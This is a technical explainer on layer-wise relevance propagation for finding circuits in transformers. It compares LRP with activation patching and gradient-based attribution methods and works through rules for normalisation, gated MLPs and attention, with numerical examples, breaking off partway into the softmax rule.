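# Layer-wise relevance propagation for finding circuits in transformers

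## Components, edges and how their importance is measured

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a neural network's output by passing one output score backward through the network, layer by layer, and giving each earlier unit a share of the score, called its relevance. Researchers long used it mainly to find which parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, led to a prediction. Since 2025 they have also used it inside language models to look for circuits, which are small sets of internal parts and connections proposed to be responsible for some behaviour. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version they usually use for this, relevance patching (RelP).

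Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior by its internal computations. Researchers in this field were already using direct interventions on the model, and gradient-based estimates of their effects, before they adopted LRP. LRP's contribution makes sense only in comparison with these methods.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of naming the recipient in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which most readers would complete with "Mary". It became a standard test case after *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small performs it. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters, tiny by present standards. It gets roughly 80% of IOI prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).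 Scoring is easy because the answer is a single token.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, its logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The usual quantity to trace in IOI is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, prefer it to the log-probability of the right answer, which can also rise when part of the model boosts both names. The aim is to find which parts of GPT-2 small make this difference large.

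### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and nearly all later language models, keeps one vector for each token of the prompt. Each layer changes these vectors in two steps. First, a set of attention heads brings in information from earlier positions, and then an MLP (a small feedforward network) processes each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this running sum, called the residual stream, the standard way to view transformers.

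The addition has a useful consequence. Write $y_0$ for the embedding of the input and $y_j$ for the output of component $j$, where a component is a head or an MLP. Then, as Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) write it in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*,

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big).$$

Each component's input is the sum of the outputs of everything upstream of it, so the output of a head in layer 0 reaches a head in layer 9 directly. One can draw the model as a graph with a node for each component and an edge from each component to every later one.

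The model computes the logits by applying a linear map to the final residual stream, which is a sum of component outputs, so each logit splits into one term per component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this decomposition. GPT-2 also normalises the final vector before the map, so the split is exact only if one holds the normalisation's scale fixed. The terms measure only direct contributions, so ranking components by them can miss important ones. In the IOI circuit, the name mover heads write the correct name into the final position, while the S-inhibition heads work against the repeated name largely by changing where the name movers attend. An S-inhibition head may therefore have almost no direct term even though the answer depends on it, because its influence runs along edges to other heads.

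GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, which makes 158 nodes including the input and the logits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges. There are more edges than pairs of nodes because each head reads the residual stream three times, for its query, key and value. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value determines what information it moves. Counting these inputs separately, 31,320 edges end in heads, 1,014 in MLPs and 157 in the logits. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger, has 3.88 million edges according to Bhaskar and colleagues.

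### Patching and its linear estimate

The most direct way to measure a component's importance is to change it and see how the model's output changes. Activation patching does this with a pair of prompts. The original input is the sentence above. For the patch input, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", so that the sentence no longer favours Mary over John. Across their dataset, GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.80 on the original inputs and 0.03 on the patch inputs.

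One runs the model on the patch input and stores its activations. Then one runs it on the original input, overwrites the activation of a single component $n$ with the stored value, and lets everything downstream recompute. With $m$ for the logit difference, the effect of the component is

$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,m(x_{\text{orig}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{orig}})\,\big],$$

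where the expectation runs over prompt pairs. If patching some head lowered the logit difference from 3.8 to 2.9, its score would be −0.9. Some authors work in the other direction. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe activation patching as putting the original's values into a run on the altered prompt, which asks what restores the behaviour instead of what breaks it.

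For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the procedure is the same except that $u$'s output is replaced only in the sum that $v$ takes as input. Every other component still receives the original value.

Patching takes a lot of compute because it needs one forward pass per component or edge for every prompt pair. Scoring all edges of GPT-2 small on 100 pairs takes more than three million passes. Finer units need even more. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for one prompt of 1,024 tokens, since each neuron is patched separately at each token position.

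Attribution patching (AtP), which Nanda introduced in a post titled *Attribution Patching*, replaces all these runs with a linear estimate. Hold the rest of the model's inputs fixed and regard $m$ as a function of one component's activation $a$. Patching moves $a$ by $\delta = a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{orig}}$, and a Taylor expansion gives

$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) = \nabla_a m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

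Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$. AtP keeps the first term and drops the rest:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{orig}}))^{\top}\, \nabla_n m(x_{\text{orig}})\big].$$

Two forward passes, one for each prompt, give the activations of every component, and one backward pass from the logit difference gives every gradient. The number of passes no longer depends on the number of components.

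Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) presented in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extends the estimate to edges. One might expect this to need a gradient for each edge. It doesn't, because the input of $v$ is just the sum of its incoming edges, and nudging any one term of a sum changes the sum by the same amount. The gradient with respect to the edge therefore equals the gradient with respect to $v$'s input, which ordinary backpropagation computes anyway:

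$$\hat{c}_{\text{EAP}}(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{patch}} - z_u^{\text{orig}})^{\top}\, \nabla_v m(x_{\text{orig}}),$$

with $z_u$ for the output of $u$. The 32,491 scores are then dot products between differences at the sending end and gradients at the receiving end, still at a price of two forward passes and one backward pass. To get a circuit one keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. The absolute value matters, since some heads in GPT-2 small push against the right name in IOI, and they are part of how the model does the task too.

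### Where gradients go wrong

AtP uses the slope at the original input to predict the effect of a change of size $\delta$. This prediction can be badly wrong for attention weights. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key varies, the attention weight that softmax assigns to it behaves like a sigmoid of its score. Suppose the score is 6 on the original input and −2 on the patch input. The weight then drops from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 6 is about 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of −8 predicts a drop of only 0.02. AtP would therefore rank this key near the bottom, although patching it removes most of the attention to that position.

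This problem is called saturation. The function is flat where the gradient is measured but steep somewhere between there and the patched value. In the extreme case, the gradient is exactly zero and so is every score. This happens when the metric is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution has moved from the normal one. On the original input, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero too.

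Kramár and colleagues also describe how gradient-based estimates can fail when effects cancel. A component may affect the output directly and, with the opposite sign, through later components. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, patching would show a total of 0.1. But if the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, which is ten times too small.

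Gradients become noisier as networks get deeper. The gradient at an early layer is a product of the derivatives of all later layers, and in deep networks it can change erratically between nearly identical inputs, a problem known as shattering. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give noisy gradients as their main reason for looking for a replacement.

Zhang and Wang studied the dropped term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$ and found that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from the component itself. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole remaining computation was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's own activation function. The two were almost uncorrelated, so correcting only for the neuron's own nonlinearity made the estimates worse. For queries and keys, however, Kramár and colleagues got a large improvement by recomputing just the next softmax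 and using gradients from there on. Both results are probably right for the units studied, because a key feeds straight into a softmax that may be saturated, whereas much of a neuron's error builds up over many later computations.

Studies repeatedly find AtP less reliable for the residual stream and for MLP outputs. On IOI, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found it much less reliable for both than for attention outputs. The residual stream is plausibly difficult because its state holds everything the model has computed so far at that position, so patching it makes a large change, and the leading error term grows with the square of that change.

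EAP is also less reliable at the beginning of the network. On subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), Hanna and colleagues found that EAP failed to give a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, MLP 0, even though a circuit for this task hardly works without that edge. Syed and colleagues had similar trouble with edges from the embeddings on a task of completing Python documentation. When they gradually blended the original embedding into the patched one, the logit difference followed a curve, and EAP's straight-line estimate overshot it. They suggest that a mixture of two embeddings is unlike any input the model receives in normal use.

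### Averaging gradients along a path

A single slope can be misleading, so integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient at several points between a baseline and the actual input or activation. In the sigmoid example, the average slope at five evenly spaced points from −2 to 6, excluding −2, is about 0.097, which gives an estimated drop of 0.78. The true drop was 0.88, and AtP's estimate was 0.02.

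With enough points the repair is exact, because integrating the gradient along a path gives the total change. Integrating it as a single component's activation moves from its original to its patch value therefore gives the activation-patching effect. But each component then needs its own path and its own series of passes, so the method loses most of AtP's computational savings. Zhang and Wang estimate that for models with 8 billion parameters, ten-step IG over all attention heads takes about 25 GPU-days per task.

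EAP-IG, the method that Hanna and colleagues proposed, avoids this by moving the whole input at once. It runs the model on $k = 1, \dots, m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings and averages the gradients it finds at each receiving component:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{EAP-IG}}(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{patch}} - z_u^{\text{orig}})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v m\Big(x_{\text{patch}} + \tfrac{k}{m}(x_{\text{orig}} - x_{\text{patch}})\Big).$$

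The $m$ in the fraction and the sum is the number of steps, not the metric. With one step, this is plain EAP. The paper uses five steps, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP, which is manageable.

Because the path now changes every component together, the average is no longer the exact effect of patching any one edge. The blended embeddings are also the same unusual inputs that produced the bent curves Syed and colleagues found. EAP-IG still works to a degree. It correctly gives the edge into MLP 0 a high score, and its circuits were generally at least as good as EAP's, though its estimates of individual patching effects were not consistently more accurate. A cruder method, which averages the gradients at just the two original prompts, did about as well on five of the six tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using more than one point, and little from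 approximating the integral well.

### Judging a whole circuit

Good scores for individual edges do not guarantee a good circuit, because the edges act together. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything else by setting the other activations to zero or to their average over a dataset, so that they no longer carry information about the prompt. Zeros are riskier because a model may never produce them in normal operation and can break even when the ablated part didn't matter. Hanna and colleagues instead use activations from the patch input. Each component receives the sender's output from the current run for every edge inside the circuit, and the sender's stored output from the patch input for every edge outside it.

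Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives. Let $m(M)$ be the logit difference of the full model, $m(C)$ that of the model with everything outside circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with everything ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

with an ideal of 1. On IOI, Hanna and colleagues' values are $m(M) = 3.80$ and $m(\varnothing) = 0.03$. A circuit that on its own produced a logit difference of 3.23 would score $3.20 / 3.77 \approx 0.85$, which happens to be the level they aimed for, with 1–2% of the edges, or some 325 to 650 of them.

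The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit that leaves out heads that reduce the logit difference can have a larger logit difference than the full model. For example, a logit difference of 4.55 would give a score of 1.20. Such a circuit misrepresents the model even though it does the task better. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores well below and well above 1 for circuits in the small model Pythia-70M.

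A faithful circuit may also miss things. Suppose two heads do the same job and either would suffice. A circuit with only one of them passes the faithfulness test. Completeness checks for this from the other side, by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model, $M \setminus C$:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Lower completeness scores are better, and the ideal is 0. If the logit difference without the circuit fell to 0.41, the score would be $0.38 / 3.77 \approx 0.10$, and little of the behaviour would come from outside the circuit. If it stayed at 2.67, the score would be 0.70, and the circuit would be missing some backup mechanism that can produce most of the behaviour.

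Wang and colleagues originally defined completeness more strictly, so that a circuit and the model should still behave alike after any given set of parts is removed from both. There are far too many sets to test, and too small a sample gives unreliable results, so *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adopts the simpler test of removing the circuit. Even so, completeness is a less settled measure than faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), whose *MIB* is a benchmark for methods of this kind, say that completeness cannot feasibly be computed without knowing the true circuit, and they include it only for a model whose circuit is known in advance.

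LRP uses the same two forward passes and one backward pass as AtP, but changes the rules for propagating backward through each layer. RelP multiplies the change in a component's activation by the propagation coefficient these rules produce, instead of by the gradient.

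## Passing relevance back through linear layers, normalisation and MLPs

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to explain image classifiers. LRP gives every pixel a number, positive if the pixel was evidence for the predicted class and negative if it was evidence against. The numbers are meant to add up to the classifier's output score. LRP divides this score among the inputs of the last layer according to how much each contributed, then divides each share in the same way one layer further back, until it reaches the pixels.

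Suppose neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds neuron $k$ through weight $w_{ik}$, so that it contributes $a_i w_{ik}$ to $k$'s input. The relevance that $k$ passes back to $i$ is then

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k,$$

and $R_i$ is the sum of what $i$ receives from all the neurons it feeds. For each $k$ the fractions add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer:

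$$f(x) = \sum_k R_k^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by this property, called conservation, rather than by any one formula, so many different rules count as LRP. They also warned that a decomposition can satisfy the constraint without being meaningful. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's output among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. If the contributions are 6 and −1, the output is 5 and the shares are 4.29 and 0.71. The shares add up correctly, but the second input looks like evidence for the class even though it lowered the score.

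*What is relevant in a text document?* applied LRP to text classifiers in 2017, and four of its authors extended the method to recurrent networks the same year. Transformers were harder because they contain operations that the formula above doesn't cover: normalisation, smooth activation functions, and products of two activations. Ali, Schnake and colleagues proposed rules for normalisation and attention in *XAI for Transformers* (2022), but early implementations didn't pass relevance through the MLPs. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the first implementation to cover a complete transformer dates from 2023. Circuit finding needs this full coverage because a head can affect the answer through an MLP several layers later.

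### Linear layers

A neuron with inputs (2, 1), weights (3, −1) and no bias has an output of 6 − 1 = 5. If its relevance is also 5, the 0-rule divides that relevance in proportion to each input's contribution, giving shares of 6 and −1. The first share is larger than the whole output because the second input's contribution is negative.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write the relevance of a unit as its activation times a propagation coefficient, $R_i = a_i \rho_i$. This makes the connection to gradients easy to see. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, put $R_j = z_j \rho_j$ into the 0-rule:

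$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, z_j \rho_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \rho_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\rho_j.$$

Backpropagation uses the same sum to take a gradient through a linear layer, so the 0-rule on such a layer is gradient times input. In the example, the coefficients are the weights, 3 and −1. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the 0-rule for the linear layers of all eight language models on which they tested RelP. Any difference between RelP and AtP in those tests must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of the models.

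Two variants of the 0-rule do change the linear layers. The epsilon-rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, the shares in the example become 5 and −0.83. They add up to 4.17, so $\epsilon$ has absorbed 0.83 of the relevance. In general, the rule multiplies the relevance a neuron passes back by $|z_j| / (|z_j| + \epsilon)$. This factor is 5/6 here, but it would be only 1/11 for a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel and leave an output of 0.1. The rule therefore mostly suppresses such neurons, which makes the scores sparser and less noisy. It also avoids division by zero. Arras and colleagues point out that the gradient form doesn't need $\epsilon$ for this, because $z_j$ cancels before any division by it, and that the value of $\epsilon$ is rather arbitrary.

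The gamma-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, write it as

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_h x_h\,(w_{hj} + \gamma w_{hj}^+)}\, R_j,$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$ the contributions in the example become 12 and −1, and the shares are 5.45 and −0.45. The total is still 5. As $\gamma$ grows, the shares approach 5 and 0.

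Rules that favour positive contributions, such as the gamma-rule, have worked well for convolutional image networks, whereas Arras and colleagues report good results with the epsilon-rule on language. The gamma-rule seems a doubtful choice for finding circuits, because some heads push against the right answer and the rule shrinks their scores. It also boosts positive weights, which is the same as boosting positive contributions only when no input is negative. Inputs from the residual stream are often negative, and with an input of −2 and a weight of 3, the rule would double the contribution of −6.

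Under the 0-rule, biases absorb some of the relevance. If the example neuron has a bias of 1, its output and relevance are both 6. The rule assigns 6 and −1 to the inputs, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. Arras and colleagues note that the total relevance of the input tokens therefore equals the logit exactly only if all the model's biases are zero. Setting them to zero is a useful way to check an implementation. Bach and colleagues, in their linear example, instead spread the bias evenly over the inputs, which here would give 6.5 and −0.5. The inputs' relevance then adds up to 6, but this credits them with the bias's contribution.

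### Normalisation

Transformers rescale the residual stream vector before each attention layer and each MLP, and once more before computing the logits. We can see how this affects gradient times input in the simplest version, which divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).

The derivatives of the first output, 0.6, are 0.128 with respect to the first input and −0.096 with respect to the second. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. The sum is also zero for the second output and for any other vector, because doubling the whole vector doesn't change the result, so the derivative along the vector must be zero.

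Gradient times input sums to almost zero over the input to a normalisation layer in real models. RMSNorm, which Llama uses, divides the vector by its root mean square. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean and then divides by the standard deviation. Both add a tiny constant under the square root, so the sum is not exactly zero. Since every logit passes through the final normalisation, gradient times input summed over the last residual stream vector is near zero whether the logit difference is 0.1 or 10. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this relevance collapse.

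*XAI for Transformers* solves this by treating the denominator as a constant in the backward pass. In the example, the operation becomes multiplication by 0.2. The first output then passes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 back to the first input and nothing to the second, so the total is right again. Subtracting the mean in LayerNorm needs no special treatment because it is already linear.

### Activation functions and gates

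The MLPs of many recent models use an activation function called SiLU, $g(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. SiLU has a minimum near $z = -1.28$, where its output is about −0.28 and its slope is zero. A gradient passing back through this point is multiplied by zero, so everything upstream loses its score along that path even though the neuron's output is nonzero. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, has a similar minimum near $z = -0.75$.

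The identity rule passes the relevance of the output back to the input unchanged. Its coefficient is $g(z)/z$, whereas the gradient's is $g'(z)$. For SiLU, $g(z)/z$ is $\sigma(z)$. At the bottom of the dip, where $z$ is −1.28, this is about 0.22, and −1.28 × 0.22 gives the output of −0.28. ReLU outputs $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so its ratio equals its slope and the rule gives the same result as the gradient.

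The ratio $g(z)/z$ is also the average slope of the function between 0 and $z$. For a single activation function, the identity rule therefore gives the same result as IG with a baseline of zero, without the extra passes. It exactly predicts the effect of setting $z$ to zero, but it can be well off for other changes. If patching moved $z$ from −1.28 to 2, the SiLU output would rise by 2.04. The identity rule predicts a rise of 0.71, which is too small but better than the gradient's prediction of no change. If patching moved $z$ only to −1.5, the output would barely move, and the gradient's prediction would be closer.

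Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 also have a gate in each MLP. The MLP computes two sets of values from the same input, applies an activation function to one set, and multiplies the two sets neuron by neuron. Gradient times input counts such products twice. For 2 × 3 = 6, the derivative is 3 with respect to the first factor and 2 with respect to the second. Multiplying each derivative by its own factor gives 6 both times, so the total is 12 instead of 6.

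The error compounds with depth. A path through ten gated MLPs has its score doubled ten times, a factor of 1,024. Paths that skip the MLPs along the residual stream are not inflated, which would badly distort comparisons between components. The half rule divides the gradient by two at every product, which gives 3 and 3. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed this rule only for their Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models.

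### Why the total is conserved

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these rules together conserve relevance. They call this property completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. Their proof is for a replacement model that has the same forward pass as the original but treats certain nonlinear parts as constants in the backward pass.

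The argument comes down to a condition on each block of the network. Let a block have input $x$ and output $y$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that the modified backward pass uses for it. The coefficients at the input are $\rho_{\text{in}} = J^{\top}\rho_{\text{out}}$, so the total relevance at the input is

$$x^{\top}\rho_{\text{in}} = x^{\top}J^{\top}\rho_{\text{out}} = (Jx)^{\top}\rho_{\text{out}}.$$

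The total at the output is $y^{\top}\rho_{\text{out}}$. The two are equal for every $\rho_{\text{out}}$ if and only if $Jx = y$.

RMSNorm satisfies this condition once its denominator is frozen, since it then only multiplies each coordinate by a constant. Attention does too if the attention weights are also frozen, since its output is then a fixed weighted sum of value vectors. A residual connection computes $y = x + f(x)$ and has Jacobian $J = I + J_f$, so $Jx = x + f(x) = y$ whenever the block $f$ meets the condition.

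The gated MLP needs one more step. With the sigmoid factor of SiLU frozen at a vector of constants $s$, its neurons have the activations

$$h(x) = s \odot W_{\text{gate}}x \odot W_{\text{up}}x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The product rule gives

$$Jx = s \odot \big(W_{\text{up}}x \odot W_{\text{gate}}x + W_{\text{gate}}x \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big) = 2\,h(x).$$

Halving the gradient turns this into $h(x)$, and the final projection back to the residual stream is linear. Arora and colleagues also derive the factor of 2 from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If scaling the input by $\alpha$ scales the output by $\alpha^k$, then gradient times input sums to $k$ times the output. A linear layer has $k = 1$ and the frozen gated MLP has $k = 2$. The theorem also covers ordinary normalisation, where scaling the input doesn't change the output, so $k = 0$ and the total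 is zero.

Every block preserves the total relevance, so the total stays the same from the logit difference down to the embeddings. But if a linear layer has a bias $b$, then $Jx = y - b$, and $b^{\top}\rho_{\text{out}}$ is lost from the total. Llama 3, the architecture for which Arora and colleagues wrote out their rules, has no biases. GPT-2 has them in its linear layers and normalisation, so its total drifts as relevance moves back through the layers.

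Conservation also holds for the complete residual stream at a given depth, summed over all coordinates and token positions. But the scores of all the model's heads and MLPs can add up to far more than the logit difference, because when an early MLP affects the answer through a later head, the same relevance counts toward both scores.

### Implementation

Older LRP software replaces the backward function of each layer with one that computes relevance explicitly. Since the rules amount to gradient times input in the replacement model, there is a simpler way. Deep learning libraries such as PyTorch compute gradients automatically from a record of the operations in the forward pass, and they let the programmer detach a value, so that the backward pass treats it as a constant. One rewrites the nonlinear layers as follows, where square brackets mark what is detached:

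| Part of the model | Rewritten form | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | unchanged | 0-rule |
| LayerNorm | $(x - \mathrm{mean}) \,/\, [\sqrt{\mathrm{var} + \epsilon}\,]$ | normalisation rule |
| SiLU | $z \cdot [\sigma(z)]$ | identity rule |
| GELU | $z \cdot [\Phi(z)]$ | identity rule |
| Product in a gated MLP | $\tfrac{1}{2}ab + [\tfrac{1}{2}ab]$ | half rule |

$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Each rewritten form has the same value as the original, so the model's predictions don't change. An ordinary backward pass from the logit difference then produces propagation coefficients instead of gradients, and multiplying a unit's coefficient by its stored activation gives its relevance. Arras and colleagues give a proof for each rule. They also timed the approach on AttnLRP, a variant that passes relevance through the attention weights as well. It ran 1.5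 to 1.6 times as fast as the existing toolbox on Llama-3.2-1B, and nearly twice as fast on BERT, an older language model.

Someone still has to find and rewrite the relevant lines of code for each new architecture. DynamicLRP, published by Lee and Millan Arias in December 2025, automates this by attaching rules to basic tensor operations, such as matrix multiplication or addition, rather than to whole layers. It then follows the library's record of the computation. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 recorded steps in 15 models, which included language, vision and audio transformers and the state-space model Mamba. The 25 steps it missed involved two operations.

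The main difficulty was that the library stores only the values it needs for gradients. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so the library doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but DynamicLRP needs them to divide relevance between the two. When DynamicLRP reaches an addition, it creates a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise, and continues backward until it finds an operation whose values the library stored. It recomputes the missing activations from those values and then divides the relevance. Its running time grows with model size at the same rate as ordinary backpropagation. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP matched the AttnLRP toolbox in identifying the image regions that mattered, and ran about 60% faster but used about 65% more memory.

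These tests concern inputs, not circuits, and an operation counts as covered if any rule exists for it. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the terms. This is essentially Bach and colleagues' counterexample, in which the terms of 6 + (−1) receive 4.29 and 0.71, so the negative term gets positive relevance. The residual stream is a long series of additions, so in a search for circuits this rule would make it hard to tell heads that support the answer from heads that oppose it. The detaching approach avoids this problem because addition copies the coefficient to both terms, and the terms keep their own signs.

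### Conservation and causal accuracy

Conservation fixes the sum of the relevance scores, but it does not establish that the scores are causally accurate. Activation patching instead measures the effect of changing one component, and the effects of separate changes need not add up to the output.

The product 2 × 3 shows how conserving relevance can conflict with predicting the effect of an intervention. Setting either factor to zero removes the entire output of 6. Gradient times input correctly gives 6 for each factor, while the half rule gives 3. Any rule that conserves relevance must get at least one factor wrong, because the true effects add up to 12. The half rule does better when a patch sets both factors to zero, as it can in a gated MLP, where both come from the same vector. This removes 6, which matches the sum of the half rule's shares. But if the patch shrinks the vector by only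 10%, the product falls by 1.14, to 1.8 × 2.7 = 4.86. The gradient's prediction of a 1.2 drop is then closer than the half rule's 0.6.

Freezing the normalisation has similarly mixed results. For the vector (3, 4), setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the first output from 0.6 to 0. The frozen version predicts this exactly, while the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.38. Setting the second coordinate to zero instead raises the first output from 0.6 to 1, because the vector gets shorter. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.38, which is nearly right, while the frozen version predicts no change. This error is probably small for most components of a real model, since a single head usually changes the length of the residual stream vector only slightly. It could matter for the few components with very large outputs.

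For small enough changes, the gradient is by definition more accurate than the LRP rules, so the rules can only be more accurate for larger changes. The examples in which they are exact all involve setting something to zero. RelP instead multiplies the coefficients by the difference in activations between two prompts, and the conservation proof doesn't cover this case. The only way to tell whether the resulting scores are accurate is to compare them with the effects of actual interventions.

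## Passing relevance back through attention

Attention is the hardest transformer layer for LRP because its weights are not parameters of the model. Each head computes them afresh from the input. The head forms a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can see. The dot product of the query with a key, after scaling, is that position's attention score $t_i$. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

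$$A_i = \frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i A_i v_i.$$

An input vector can therefore affect the output through the weights as well as through its value.

If a head attends to two positions with scores of 1.10 and 0, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. With scalar values of 4 and −2, the head outputs 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Gradient times input credits the two values with a total of 2.5, but also credits the weights. The derivative of the output with respect to the first score is $A_1(v_1 - o) = 1.125$, and multiplying it by the score gives 1.24. The second score is 0 and adds nothing. Because a score is the product of a query and a key, both get the full 1.24, so the total is 4.97, almost twice the output.

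*XAI for Transformers* shows that, in general, the surplus is twice the covariance between scores and values, with each position weighted by its attention. The paper assumes centred inputs, but the formula holds in this example without that assumption. Scores and values usually covary because the head computes both from the same vectors. As a result, gradient times input gives some heads too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

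### Freezing the attention weights

*XAI for Transformers* treats the attention weights $A_i$ as constants in the backward pass, as it does with a factor in normalisation. Detaching $A_i$ turns the head into a linear layer with weights 0.75 and 0.25. The 0-rule then assigns the values relevance of 3 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 2.5. A similar rule had already worked for the gates of recurrent networks.

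A drawback of the frozen rule is that queries and keys get no relevance. Suppose the first score is 1.10 instead of 0 only because of an earlier head. Without that head, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would be 1 instead of 2.5, so the head is responsible for 1.5 of the 2.5. The frozen rule gives it zero relevance for this because its influence arrives through the query.

The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit affect the output mainly by changing the queries of the name mover heads. With frozen attention weights, the relevance of the answer goes through the name movers' values to whatever wrote "Mary" into the residual stream at that name's position. An S-inhibition head can still get some relevance if a later MLP or another head's value uses its output, but it gets none for its effect on where the name movers attend.

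Freezing the attention pattern is still a reasonable choice for finding which information the model moved along a given pattern. If the original and patch inputs produce the same pattern, the frozen rule makes no error in the attention layer, because the output is then linear in the values. IOI is close to the worst case for freezing, since both names are available and the task is largely to attend to the right one.

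### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives rules that also send relevance into the attention weights. One rule handles matrix products, which occur where attention weights are multiplied by values and queries by keys, and another handles softmax.

Each coordinate $p$ of the output is a sum of products $A_i v_{ip}$. AttnLRP first divides the coordinate's relevance among these products in proportion to their size, as the 0-rule would, and then splits each product's share equally between its two factors:

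$$R(A_i) = \sum_p \frac{A_i v_{ip}}{2\,o_p}\,R(o_p), \qquad R(v_{ip}) = \frac{A_i v_{ip}}{2\,o_p}\,R(o_p).$$

A value that several positions attend to receives a share of relevance from each of them. In practice, the method adds a small $\epsilon$ to the denominator when computing each share.

The equal split is the half rule again, and Achtibat and colleagues justify it with Shapley values. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the product over every order of introducing the factors, which all start at zero. The first factor introduced adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second adds the whole product. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half the product. In the example, the values get 1.5 and −0.25, and so do the weights.

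For softmax, AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual scores,

$$A_j = \sum_i \frac{\partial A_j}{\partial t_i}\,t_i + b_j,$$

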